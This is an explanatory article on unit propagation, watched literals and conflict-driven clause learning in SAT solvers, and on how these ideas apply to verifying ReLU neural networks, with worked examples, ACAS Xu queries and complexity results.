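# Unit propagation and clause learning: from SAT solvers to neural network verifiers

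## What do SAT solvers and neural network verifiers have in common?

A SAT solver decides whether any choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. A neural network verifier decides whether any input from a given range makes a neural network break a given rule. Although the formulas contain only true and false values and the networks compute with real numbers, both programs face much the same search when the network is built from simple units called ReLUs. They work through a long series of either-or choices, and most combinations of those choices yield no solution. Since the 1990s, builders of SAT solvers have found ways to shorten this search, and builders of verifiers have tried to borrow them.

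### Formulas, clauses and backtracking

A Boolean formula combines variables, each either true or false, by means of "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) has this example:

(x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ ¬x3)) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x3)

The formula is true when x1 is false and x2 and x3 are true. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of truth values to its variables makes it true. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a given formula is satisfiable.

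Solvers work on formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning an "and" of clauses. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Every formula has an equivalent in CNF. The formula above reduces to the single clause x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3, because it is false only when all three variables are false. CNF makes failure easy to spot because every clause needs at least one true literal. If all the literals in one clause are false, the assignment fails, whatever values the remaining variables take.

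Most modern SAT solvers descend from a procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962, now known as DPLL (the P stands for Hilary Putnam, who worked on its forerunner). At its core is backtracking. The solver guesses a value for one variable, then for another, until some clause is false. It then undoes the latest guess and tries the opposite value, and if both values have failed it goes back one guess further. Take the formula

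(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

and try "false" first each time. With a and b both false, the clause a ∨ b fails. With b true instead, a ∨ ¬b fails. That exhausts b, so the solver returns to a and makes it true. It sets b to false and tries c both ways: c false breaks ¬a ∨ c, and c true breaks ¬a ∨ ¬c. It sets b to true, tries c both ways again, and hits the same two broken clauses. No branch is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Drawn on paper, the search is a tree in which every guess is a fork, and this one has six dead ends.

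Two of the six were unnecessary. Once a is true, the conflict over c does not depend on b, but plain backtracking does not record this, so it reaches the same conflict again. DPLL avoids some of this repetition through unit propagation, which assigns a variable whenever a clause leaves only one possible value for it. Its successors avoid more by learning a new clause from each conflict.

### Networks, phases and queries

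A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive the neuron passes it on unchanged, and the neuron is active. If z is negative the neuron outputs zero, and it is inactive. These are the neuron's two phases. (At exactly zero they give the same output, and authors differ on where to put the boundary.)

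Even tiny neural networks can be hard to understand. Three ReLUs are enough to compute the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also presents a network of the same shape with less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it appears to compute the maximum with a small error. A verifier can determine how large that error gets over all inputs between 0 and 100, which even three million tests could not.

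*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a query to a verifier as an input region and an output region, where the output region usually describes bad behaviour. The answer is SAT if some input in the first region produces an output in the second, and UNSAT if none does.

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers tried replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, plus two angles and two speeds). It gives a score to each of five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues,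 2017) checked ten rules on these networks with the verifier of the same name. One rule covers an intruder that is far away and much slower: if the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. To turn this rule into a query, one keeps the conditions on the input and negates the condition on the output. The verifier then looks for an input that meets those conditions but gives "clear of conflict" a score above 1,500.

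Image classifiers need a different kind of rule. Nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and Bollig notes that anyone who could would probably not need the network. The rule can instead require that small changes to a particular picture do not change its label. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. The input region is then a small box around the picture, and the output region contains every output that gives a wrong label. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the box has 3,072 dimensions and there are 99 wrong labels.

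Both queries describe the failure, so UNSAT is the good answer. SAT means that the verifier has found a counterexample. UNSAT means that none of the infinitely many inputs in the region is a counterexample, so the property is proved. On the rule about distant intruders, Katz and colleagues got UNSAT for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Another rule, tested on one network, came out SAT. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network was supposed to either repeat that advisory or switch to "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The answer can also change with the size of the region. Around one test point, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 609 seconds to prove that there was none for δ = 0.025.

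A SAT answer is also easier to trust, because anyone can check it by running the network on the counterexample. The organisers of the field's annual competition do this check, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An UNSAT answer usually comes with nothing comparable to check. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

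### Why both problems are hard

If the phase of every neuron is fixed, each active neuron outputs its weighted sum, each inactive neuron outputs zero, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Each phase also imposes a linear inequality, since an active neuron's weighted sum must not be negative and an inactive neuron's must not be positive. Checking whether any input satisfies all of these inequalities and the query is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

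There can be far too many such problems to solve one by one. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ phase patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. A formula with n variables likewise has 2ⁿ assignments. SAT solvers and verifiers therefore have to rule out huge numbers of combinations together, and often they can. Reluplex proved the rule about distant intruders for 41 networks using about 1.5 million splits in total. The deepest chain of nested splits in a network averaged 47, out of a possible 300.

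Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Image networks are still difficult. On CIFAR-100, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries within 100 seconds each. The proposers had removed the easiest pictures from that set.

No cleverness is likely to remove the worst case, because both problems are NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all instances of such a problem in polynomial time. SAT was the first problem for which anyone proved this. Katz and colleagues argued that ReLU verification is NP-complete too, by turning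 formulas with three literals per clause into networks:

- A truth value becomes an input, 0 for false and 1 for true.
- The negation of x becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The output adds up the clause values, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

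If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the query would be SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But network inputs are real numbers. The construction tries to keep them near 0 or 1 by also requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for some tiny ε, but x = 0.5 meets this requirement too, since both terms are zero there. With every input at 0.5, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

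*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out flaws in the proof and repaired them, so the result stands. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a neat repair by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which, between 0 and 1, holds only at the two endpoints.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that verification belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phase of every neuron, because once the right phases are given, the rest of the problem is a single linear program. The hard part is therefore choosing the phases, which is a series of yes-or-no decisions, and finding the real numbers is comparatively easy. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard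 for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so considering only shallow networks does not remove the difficulty.

Translating formulas into networks is also useful for testing verifiers. One set of problems in the 2026 competition consists of 100 random formulas rewritten as ReLU networks. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. The right answers are known beforehand, so a wrong answer reveals a bug in the verifier. Vibecheck decided all 100 correctly, as did NeuralSAT, whose overall design comes from SAT solving.

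### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work through by hand comes from the paper that introduced NeuralSAT, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)

x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

Duong and colleagues prove that x5 ≤ 0 for all allowed inputs. The property used here is slightly stricter, x5 ≤ −0.25, so the query is whether any allowed input gives x5 > −0.25. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 2, the neurons output 2.5 and 0, and x5 is −3.5, far below the threshold, but this single test doesn't rule out a violation at another input.

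The Boolean variable v3 is true when the neuron x3 is active, and v4 is true when x4 is active. The two neurons have four possible combinations of phases (active or inactive), and each combination has its own linear problem.

| v3 | v4 | Conditions on the inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 | x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 |
| true | false | −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | x5 = 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 2 |
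| false | true | −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 | x5 = x1 + x2 − 2 |
| false | false | −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | x5 = −1 |

The query is SAT if at least one row has an allowed input with x5 > −0.25, and UNSAT if no row does. A verifier could solve all four rows in turn. With 300 neurons there are too many rows for that, so it has to search as a SAT solver does, fixing one phase at a time and abandoning a branch as soon as the phases chosen so far rule out a counterexample.

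Nearly every part of a SAT solver's search has a counterpart in a neural network verifier's, but a verifier's deductions don't come with explicit reasons. When a SAT solver uses the clause ¬a ∨ c to conclude that c is true, the clause shows that the reason is a being true. A verifier reaches similar conclusions by computing bounds. If it has fixed the phases (active or inactive) of twenty neurons and then finds that another neuron's input is at least 0.5, that neuron must be active. But the bound doesn't show which of the twenty phases the conclusion depended on, and the verifier needs that information to learn from a dead end.

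| In a SAT solver | In a ReLU verifier |
|---|---|
| Boolean variable | Phase of a neuron |
| Guessing a variable's value | Splitting on a neuron, that is, trying one of its phases |
| Unit propagation: a clause leaves one literal open, which must be true | Implied phase: the bounds leave a neuron only one phase |
| Conflict: a clause is false | Conflict: the linear program has no solution |
| Learned clause over variables | Learned clause over phases |
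| SAT: a satisfying assignment | SAT: a counterexample |
| UNSAT: no assignment works | UNSAT: the property is proved |
| A clause contains the reasons for what it forces | **No counterpart:** a bound does not show which phases it depends on |

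## How does unit propagation work?

### The rule and the loop

A unit clause is a clause in which every literal but one is false and the remaining literal has no value yet. That literal must be true for the clause to be satisfied. For example, once a is true, c must be true to satisfy ¬a ∨ c. This is a deduction rather than a guess, because no solution that agrees with the values chosen so far can make c false.

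Unit propagation repeats this step for as long as it can. The solver keeps a list, called the trail, of all the literals it has made true, in order, and works through it:

1. Take the next literal on the trail and look at the clauses that contain its negation, since only those have just lost a literal.
2. If one of them is now a unit clause, make its open literal true, add that literal to the end of the trail, and store the clause as the reason.
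3. If one of them is now false, stop and report a conflict.
4. At the end of the trail, stop. The solver is ready for its next guess.

One guess can lead to a long chain of forced assignments, because each forced literal may turn other clauses into unit clauses. The loop always ends, since each step assigns another variable and there are finitely many variables. If it ends without a conflict, it has reached a fixed point, where no unit clause is left.

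*Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (Dixon, Ginsberg and Parkes, 2011) describes how DPLL runs this loop before every guess. On the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c), plain backtracking ran into six dead ends. With propagation, the solver guesses only a and runs into two. If a is false, the first clause forces b to be true, which makes the second clause false. If a is true, the third clause forces c to be true, which makes the fourth clause false.

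### Four clauses and a conflict

Duong and colleagues explain propagation in NeuralSAT with four clauses, which look like this with letters for the variables:

- C1: ¬p ∨ q
- C2: ¬p ∨ r ∨ t
- C3: ¬q ∨ s
- C4: ¬r ∨ ¬s

Suppose the solver begins by making t false. This is its first free choice, so the decision level is 1. C2 still has two open literals, so it doesn't force a value for either. At levels 2 and 3 the solver picks values for the variables u and w, which occur only in other clauses. At level 4 it makes p true.

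Now ¬p is false, so C1 forces q, and C2 forces r because t is also false. The next literal on the trail, q, turns C3 into a unit clause that forces s. The solver then processes r, which makes ¬r false in C4. The other literal in C4, ¬s, is already false, so every literal in C4 is false and the solver has reached a conflict.

The solver can reconstruct all of this from the reasons it stored:

| Literal made true | Level | Reason clause | Follows from |
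|---|---|---|---|
| ¬t | 1 | none (decision) | – |
| p | 4 | none (decision) | – |
| q | 4 | C1 | p |
| r | 4 | C2 | p and ¬t |
| s | 4 | C3 | q |
| conflict | 4 | C4 | r and s |

This record is the implication graph. Each true literal is a node, and each forced literal has arrows coming from the literals that forced it, labelled with the reason clause. Arrows enter the conflict from r and s. Tracing back from s leads to q and then p, while tracing back from r leads to p and ¬t. The decisions on u and w are also nodes, but no path connects them to the conflict, so they played no part in it, even though the solver made them more recently than the decision on t. Conflict analysis, the subject of the next section, traces back through this graph to build a learned clause.

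A literal's decision level records only which guess triggered its deduction, but the deduction could in principle depend on every earlier guess. For example, the literal r has level 4 but also depends on a choice made at level 1. The reason clause shows exactly which assignments led to the deduction, and storing it adds almost no work because the solver is already using the clause at that moment.

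If the solver had checked C4 after forcing r but before checking C3, C4 would have been a unit clause and forced s to be false, and C3 would have failed instead. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026) explain in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* that the order affects neither the fixed point nor whether propagation reaches a conflict, but it can affect which clause turns out to be false. Since the solver learns from that clause, a different order can change the rest of the search. In *Prioritised Unit Propagation by Partitioning the Watch Lists*, Kaiser, Clausecker and Mavroskoufis (2023) changed CaDiCaL, a leading solver, to first check newly learned clauses and clauses that took part in recent conflicts. This made it 5–10% faster on the problems of the 2021 SAT Competition.

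### Where the running time goes

SAT solvers spend most of their time on propagation. Dixon and colleagues timed the solver zChaff on microprocessor verification problems. On the problems it could not solve within 100 seconds, it spent an average of 89.4% of its time propagating. Among the problems it did solve, the share grew with difficulty. zChaff implements the Chaff solver, which Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues presented in *Chaff* (2001). They reported that propagation took more than 90% of the time on most problems and about 80% on some hard ones, with the rest split evenly between choosing variables and analysing conflicts.

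Later measurements are in the same range. *Profiling minisat based on user defined execution time* (2019) recorded 77% for one short run of MiniSat, a small solver that many researchers build on. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) reports 88.9% for propagation, 9.2% for conflict analysis and 1.9% for decisions. Those figures come from a Python rewrite of MiniSat run on random formulas with at most 100 variables, so the older zChaff figure is probably a better guide to industrial problems.

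A single propagation is fast. In tests reported in *Unit Propagation with Stable Watches* (Iser and Balyo, 2021), CaDiCaL carried out about 1.06 million per second on competition problems. Much of the time goes to fetching clauses, which are scattered across the computer's memory. A processor keeps a small table of recently used memory pages, and does a slower lookup when it needs a page that is not in the table. *Towards Faster Reasoners By Using Transparent Huge Pages* (Fichte, Manthey and colleagues, 2020) reports that 90% of these slow lookups in MiniSat happened during propagation, most of them when the solver opened the next clause. Opening fewer clauses is therefore a good way to speed up propagation.

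### Watching two literals per clause

The simplest way to find unit clauses is to read every clause after every assignment. It is much better to read only the clauses that contain the newly false literal. Some solvers of the 1990s avoided reading the clauses by keeping two counters for each, one for true literals and one for unassigned ones. But the counters change whenever any literal in the clause gains or loses a value. Dixon and colleagues estimate that this means accessing four times as many clauses, which saves work only if clauses have more than four literals on average.

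Chaff's solution starts from the fact that most of these updates are useless. In a clause with ten literals, nothing happens when the first, second or eighth becomes false. The clause matters only once nine are false. As long as two of its literals are not false, it cannot be a unit clause, so it is enough to keep an eye on two. The solver picks two such literals in each clause to watch, and for each literal it keeps a list of the clauses in which it is watching that literal. When a literal becomes false, the solver visits only the clauses on that literal's list. In each of them it looks for a replacement:

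- If the clause has another literal that is not false and that the solver is not yet watching, the solver watches that one instead.
- If there is none, everything depends on the other watched literal. If it is open, the clause is a unit clause and forces it. If it is true, there is nothing to do. If it is false, there is a conflict.

Watching one literal per clause would be enough to detect every false clause, as Kaiser and colleagues point out, but the solver would miss unit clauses. If the watched literal were the only one still unassigned, nothing would prompt the solver to check the clause.

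Watching two literals saves the most work on long clauses, and learned clauses are often long. When one of a clause's l literals becomes false, the chance that it is a watched literal is about 2/l. If it is, the solver reads the clause, which takes up to l steps. The expected number of steps is therefore at most about two, however long the clause is.

The clause C2, ¬p ∨ r ∨ t, shows what happens on backtracking. Suppose the solver starts by watching r and t. When t becomes false at level 1, the solver visits C2, finds that ¬p is open, and watches ¬p in place of t. It does not touch C2 at levels 2 and 3. At level 4, ¬p becomes false and no other literal can replace it, so C2 forces r. After the conflict, the solver erases the values from level 4. Both watched literals, ¬p and r, are then open again, as the scheme requires, so the solver does not need to change the watches. The same would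 be true if it backtracked far enough to erase the value of t as well. If it later made t false again, it would not visit C2, because it no longer watches t there.

This works in general because backtracking only removes values, and removing values cannot make a literal false. A clause may contain a false watched literal, as C2 did after p became true, but only if the other watched literal is true (or there is a conflict). The false literal was then assigned at the same level as the true one or later, so any backtracking that unassigns the true literal also unassigns the false one. The solver still has to erase the values, which takes constant time per variable, but it doesn't have to update the clauses. With counters, it would also have to reverse every change to them.

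The watches do not return to their old positions when the solver backtracks, so it may recheck literals on the same branch. Gent (2013), in *Optimal Implementation of Watched Literals and More General Techniques*, proved that this adds little work if each search for a replacement starts where the last one stopped and wraps around at the end of the clause. The number of checks per branch, averaged over the search tree, is then less than twice the length of the clause. MiniSat started each search at the beginning of the clause. When Gent changed this in a stripped-down MiniSat, the mean time over 594 problems fell from 182.6 to 141.6 seconds, but the full solver showed no significant gain. According to Iser and Balyo, leading solvers now start where the last search stopped. They also store one extra literal of the clause next to each watch, and if that literal is true they skip the clause without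 reading it.

Counters are still useful when there is no backtracking. Nadel and colleagues use them in a program for graphics processors that propagates up to about 100,000 partial assignments at once. When an assignment leads to a conflict, the program discards it, so it never has to restore a counter.

### What propagation misses

Unit propagation derives only correct consequences of a formula, but it can miss some. For example, the clauses a ∨ b and a ∨ ¬b each have two open literals, so there is no unit clause and propagation does nothing. Yet a must be true, because if it were false, the first clause would require b to be true and the second would require b to be false. Propagation misses this because deriving a requires combining the two clauses, and the unit rule uses only one clause at a time.

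The example with p, q, r and s has the same kind of gap. Once t is false, p cannot be true, as the conflict showed. Propagation did not derive this at level 1, and the solver made two irrelevant decisions before it reached the conflict.

Solvers accept these gaps because closing them all would take far too long. A formula implies *a* exactly when it has no solution with *a* false, so finding every implied literal is as hard as solving the whole problem. Propagating along one branch, by contrast, takes time proportional to the length of the formula if the solver keeps suitable lists. The gaps never lead to a wrong answer, because once every variable has a value, propagation detects any false clause. They only delay the answer, often briefly. If the solver guesses that *a* is false, propagation finds the conflict immediately, and the solver can learn the clause *a* and keep it for the rest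 of the search.

A solver can also find forced values that propagation alone misses, by trying each value of a variable in turn and propagating. If a = false leads to a conflict, a must be true. Dixon and colleagues describe solvers that ran such trials mainly to decide which variable to guess next. Doing this for every variable was so slow that later versions used a quick estimate to pick a few candidates and ran the trials only on those.

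Unit propagation can decide satisfiability on its own when every clause in the formula is a Horn clause, which has at most one positive literal (an unnegated variable). For example, the Horn clause ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z is equivalent to the rule "if x and y, then z". A clause that consists of one positive literal is a fact, and a clause with only negated variables forbids those variables from all being true. Propagation starts from the facts, applies the rules, and reports a conflict if it reaches a forbidden combination.

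If unit propagation stops without a conflict on a Horn formula, the formula is satisfiable, because setting every unassigned variable to false makes every clause true. Any clause that was not already true had at least two unassigned literals, since otherwise it would have been a unit clause or false. At most one of them was positive, so at least one was a negated variable, which is now true. Unit propagation therefore always finds a conflict when a Horn formula is unsatisfiable, without guessing any variable's value.

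Even on Horn clauses, unit propagation can miss variables that must be false, although it finds every variable that must be true. For example, ¬a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ ¬b together imply that a is false, but propagation derives nothing from them. It missed ¬p in the same way, since C1 to C4 are all effectively Horn clauses once t is false.

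## How does a SAT solver learn from a conflict?

When propagation makes a clause false, the solver has to undo at least one guess. Before doing so, modern solvers trace the failure back through the stored reason clauses, derive a new clause, and add it to the formula so that propagation can use it during the rest of the search. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and it differs from plain backtracking, which keeps no record of why a guess failed.

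### From the false clause to the learned clause

The derivation needs only one rule, resolution, which merges a clause containing x with a clause containing ¬x and drops both literals. From A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, it produces the resolvent A ∨ B.

In the four-clause example, the solver made t false at level 1, guessed values for u and w, and then made p true at level 4. Propagation then made C4 false. To analyse this conflict, the solver starts with C4 as the current clause and goes back along the trail. Whenever it meets a forced literal whose negation is in the current clause, it resolves the current clause with that literal's reason.

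| Forced literal | Current clause | Reason clause | Resolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | ¬r ∨ ¬s (C4) | ¬q ∨ s (C3) | ¬q ∨ ¬r |
| r | ¬q ∨ ¬r | ¬p ∨ r ∨ t (C2) | ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ t |
| q | ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ t | ¬p ∨ q (C1) | ¬p ∨ t |

Each step replaces a literal with the literals that forced it. For example, q forced s, so ¬q replaces ¬s. Like C4, all the clauses in the table's last column are false under the current assignment. The last one, ¬p ∨ t, is the learned clause. It rules out every assignment in which p is true and t is false, whatever the values of u, w and the other variables.

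The solver stops there because ¬p is the only literal left from level 4, the current level. The earlier clauses each had two. A learned clause with exactly one literal from the current level is called an asserting clause, and nearly all solvers stop at the first one they reach.

The variable left over corresponds to a unique implication point (UIP) in the implication graph. A UIP is a literal at the current level that lies on every path from that level's decision to the conflict. The decision itself is always a UIP, so the solver can always find an asserting clause. The first UIP is the one closest to the conflict.

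In the example, the first UIP is the decision p. Suppose the solver had instead guessed another variable, m, at level 4, and a fifth clause, ¬m ∨ p, had then forced p. Both m and p would be UIPs, and the solver would still stop at ¬p ∨ t. One more resolution step would give ¬m ∨ t, which is also asserting but less useful. If t is false, ¬p ∨ t makes p false, and the fifth clause then makes m false too. The clause ¬m ∨ t would make m false but leave p unassigned, so the solver could later make p true another way and run into the same conflict again.

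### Why the learned clause is safe to add

A learned clause never removes a solution, because every solution of the formula satisfies it. Suppose an assignment makes both A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x true. If x is false, A must be true, and if x is true, B must be true, so A ∨ B is true either way. Each clause in the derivation therefore follows from the clauses before it, and so from the formula. The same holds when the solver uses older learned clauses as reasons, since the formula implies those too.

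One can also check a learned clause without repeating its derivation, by setting all its literals to false and confirming that unit propagation reaches a conflict. For ¬p ∨ t, p is set to true and t to false, and propagation on C1 to C4 then reaches a conflict as before. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) explains that a solver can therefore justify an UNSAT answer by writing out its learned clauses in order, for a separate program to check one by one. Solvers now usually write proofs in a more general format called DRAT, because some of their preprocessing steps go beyond resolution.

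The learned clause ¬p ∨ t already follows from the existing clauses, but adding it lets unit propagation make an inference it missed in this example. Once t is false, the clause immediately forces p to be false.

*Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (Vinyals, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows what makes this possible. In the last row of the table, both clauses being resolved contain ¬p, and the result keeps only one copy. This always happens at the first UIP. Just before the last step, the current clause and the reason clause each have at least two literals from the current level. Resolution removes one from each, and the result has only one, so the literals left over from the two clauses must be the same. In the implication graph, this corresponds to two paths that leave p separately and meet at the conflict. Propagation can follow both paths forwards from p, but it cannot derive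 ¬p from the fact that they meet.

### Jumping back from level 4 to level 1

After learning ¬p ∨ t, the solver looks for the highest decision level among the clause's literals other than ¬p. The only one is t, assigned at level 1, so the solver erases the values it assigned at levels 2, 3 and 4, which are those of u, w, p, q, r and s. Since t is still false, the learned clause is now a unit clause and forces p to be false at level 1.

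This is backjumping, or nonchronological backtracking. Plain backtracking would have returned to level 3 and tried p = false there, below two guesses unrelated to the conflict. If it later changed u or w, it could guess p = true again and repeat the conflict. After the backjump, ¬p is a forced literal with ¬p ∨ t as its reason, which the solver can use when it analyses later conflicts.

If a learned clause has only one literal, the solver goes back to level 0, where no guess is in force, and the literal stays true for the rest of the search. A conflict at level 0 means the formula is unsatisfiable.

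Backjumping also discards assignments that may have been fine. The solver may then choose the same values for u and w again and repeat the propagation that followed. Buss and Nordström mention a solver from 2018 that sometimes goes back just one level instead, and that did very well on certain kinds of problems. Going back one level works here because ¬p ∨ t is also a unit clause at levels 2 and 3.

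The search always ends if the solver keeps its learned clauses, because it cannot learn the same clause twice and there are only finitely many clauses over a given set of variables. For example, if ¬p ∨ t had been in the formula from the start, propagation would have made p false at level 1, and the solver could not have reached this conflict.

Without the reason clauses, the solver could learn only that the four decisions together fail, which is the clause t ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬p. This full-path clause negates every decision on the path. It rules out one combination of values for four variables, a sixteenth of all assignments, whereas ¬p ∨ t rules out a quarter. The second-highest level in the full-path clause is 3, so the solver would go back only one level, as in plain backtracking. The clause would also hardly ever help, because that exact combination of decisions cannot come up again unless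 the solver restarts, as Zhang, Madigan and colleagues (2001) point out in *Efficient Conflict Driven Learning in a Boolean Satisfiability Solver*.

### Where the method came from

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented the solver GRASP in 1996. In a longer paper, *GRASP* (1999), they describe a conflict as a sign that a clause is missing from the formula. If a formula contained all the strongest clauses it implies, propagation would derive every consequence of every guess, and no conflict could occur. But such a formula can be exponentially large, so GRASP adds an implied clause only when a conflict reveals that it was missing. It uses the clause to decide how far to jump back, to avoid similar conflicts later, and to find values that a solution must have.

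Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag arrived at a similar method from research on constraint satisfaction, where variables can have more than two values and programs already recorded failed combinations. Their 1997 paper, *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*, tested backjumping and learning separately. They ran each version of their solver 100 times per problem, with different random choices and usually a ten-minute limit. On two hard circuit-fault problems, the version with neither technique failed in every run. Backjumping alone was enough to solve the first problem in all 100 runs, but the second still failed in 23. Learning made the first problem easy, and the right kind of learning also sped up the second considerably.

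On planning problems, they compared their learning solver with Tableau. Tableau most resembled their version without learning, except that it used backjumping and was better optimised. The learning solver took 192.5 seconds on average to prove that one delivery problem had no plan of a given length, while Tableau had not finished after 12 hours. But Tableau was faster on one problem about stacking blocks, taking 16.9 seconds compared with the learning solver's 119.

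These early solvers learned different clauses from the same conflict. Bayardo and Schrag's solver, rel_sat, traced the conflict back to the current level's decision, so in the example with m it would have learned ¬m ∨ t. GRASP could learn several clauses from a conflict, including the one at the first UIP. Zhang and colleagues implemented these schemes and several new ones in one solver, zChaff, and tested them on 115 problems from hardware verification and planning. Learning only the first-UIP clause gave the best results overall, whether zChaff chose variables in its usual way or in a fixed order.

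They published detailed figures for three hard problems. These are the ones for an unsatisfiable processor verification problem with 19,148 variables:

| Learning scheme | Decisions (millions) | Learned clauses (millions) | Literals per learned clause | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UIP only | 1.91 | 0.18 | 405 | 522 |
| rel_sat | 4.71 | 0.76 | 384 | 1,997 |
| GRASP | 1.07 | 1.06 | 587 | 2,173 |

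GRASP's scheme needed the fewest decisions, since it learned the first-UIP clause along with others. But it stored almost six times as many clauses as the first-UIP scheme, and propagation had to work through them all. The rel_sat scheme, like first-UIP, learned one clause per conflict. Its clauses were slightly shorter, but it needed more than twice as many decisions. The paper's abstract gives the speedup over existing schemes as at least twofold, but on one of the three problems, a multiplier circuit, the speedup over rel_sat's scheme was about 1.8 (340 seconds against 613).

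The experiments also contradicted the common belief that shorter clauses are better. Because a clause with fewer literals rules out more assignments, Zhang and colleagues tried schemes designed to produce short ones. One searched for the smallest set of literals that explained the conflict, and another traced the conflict all the way back to decisions. Both did worse than the first UIP. Zhang and colleagues offered no full explanation, and wrote that there was very little insight into what made one learning scheme better than another.

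More than two decades later, Vinyals and colleagues write that nearly every CDCL solver still learns first-UIP clauses. They also mention more recent work that identifies cases where continuing past the first UIP is worthwhile.

### Shortening learned clauses

Although stopping at the first UIP works best, the clause found there often contains literals that the solver can remove. In an example from Buss and Nordström, a, b and c are true from earlier levels, and the solver has just learned

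¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬y

where y is the first UIP. The formula also contains ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, so a and b together imply c. Resolving the two clauses on c gives ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬y. The literal ¬c has disappeared and nothing has replaced it, because ¬a and ¬b were already there.

Clause minimisation shortens the learned clause by removing redundant literals. For each literal from an earlier decision level, the solver looks up the clause that forced its variable's value. If all the other literals of that clause are already in the learned clause, the solver can drop the literal. A more thorough version also follows chains of these forcing clauses, and drops a literal if every chain leads back to literals that stay in the learned clause.

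The shorter clause implies the longer one, so minimisation loses nothing. It also does not change how far the solver jumps back. If a and b forced c, then c has the same decision level as the later of the two, which is still in the clause. Minimisation can help where Zhang and colleagues' short-clause schemes did not because it only removes literals, while those schemes replaced literals near the conflict with others further back.

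### Deleting learned clauses

A solver may learn millions of clauses, and each makes propagation a little slower. Zhang and colleagues saw learned clauses with several thousand literals late in some runs, and clause collections tens of times larger than the original formula. Solvers therefore delete most learned clauses. Deleting them cannot produce a wrong answer, because the original formula implies every learned clause, but the solver may have to repeat work to relearn one. It must also keep any clause that is currently the reason for a forced literal.

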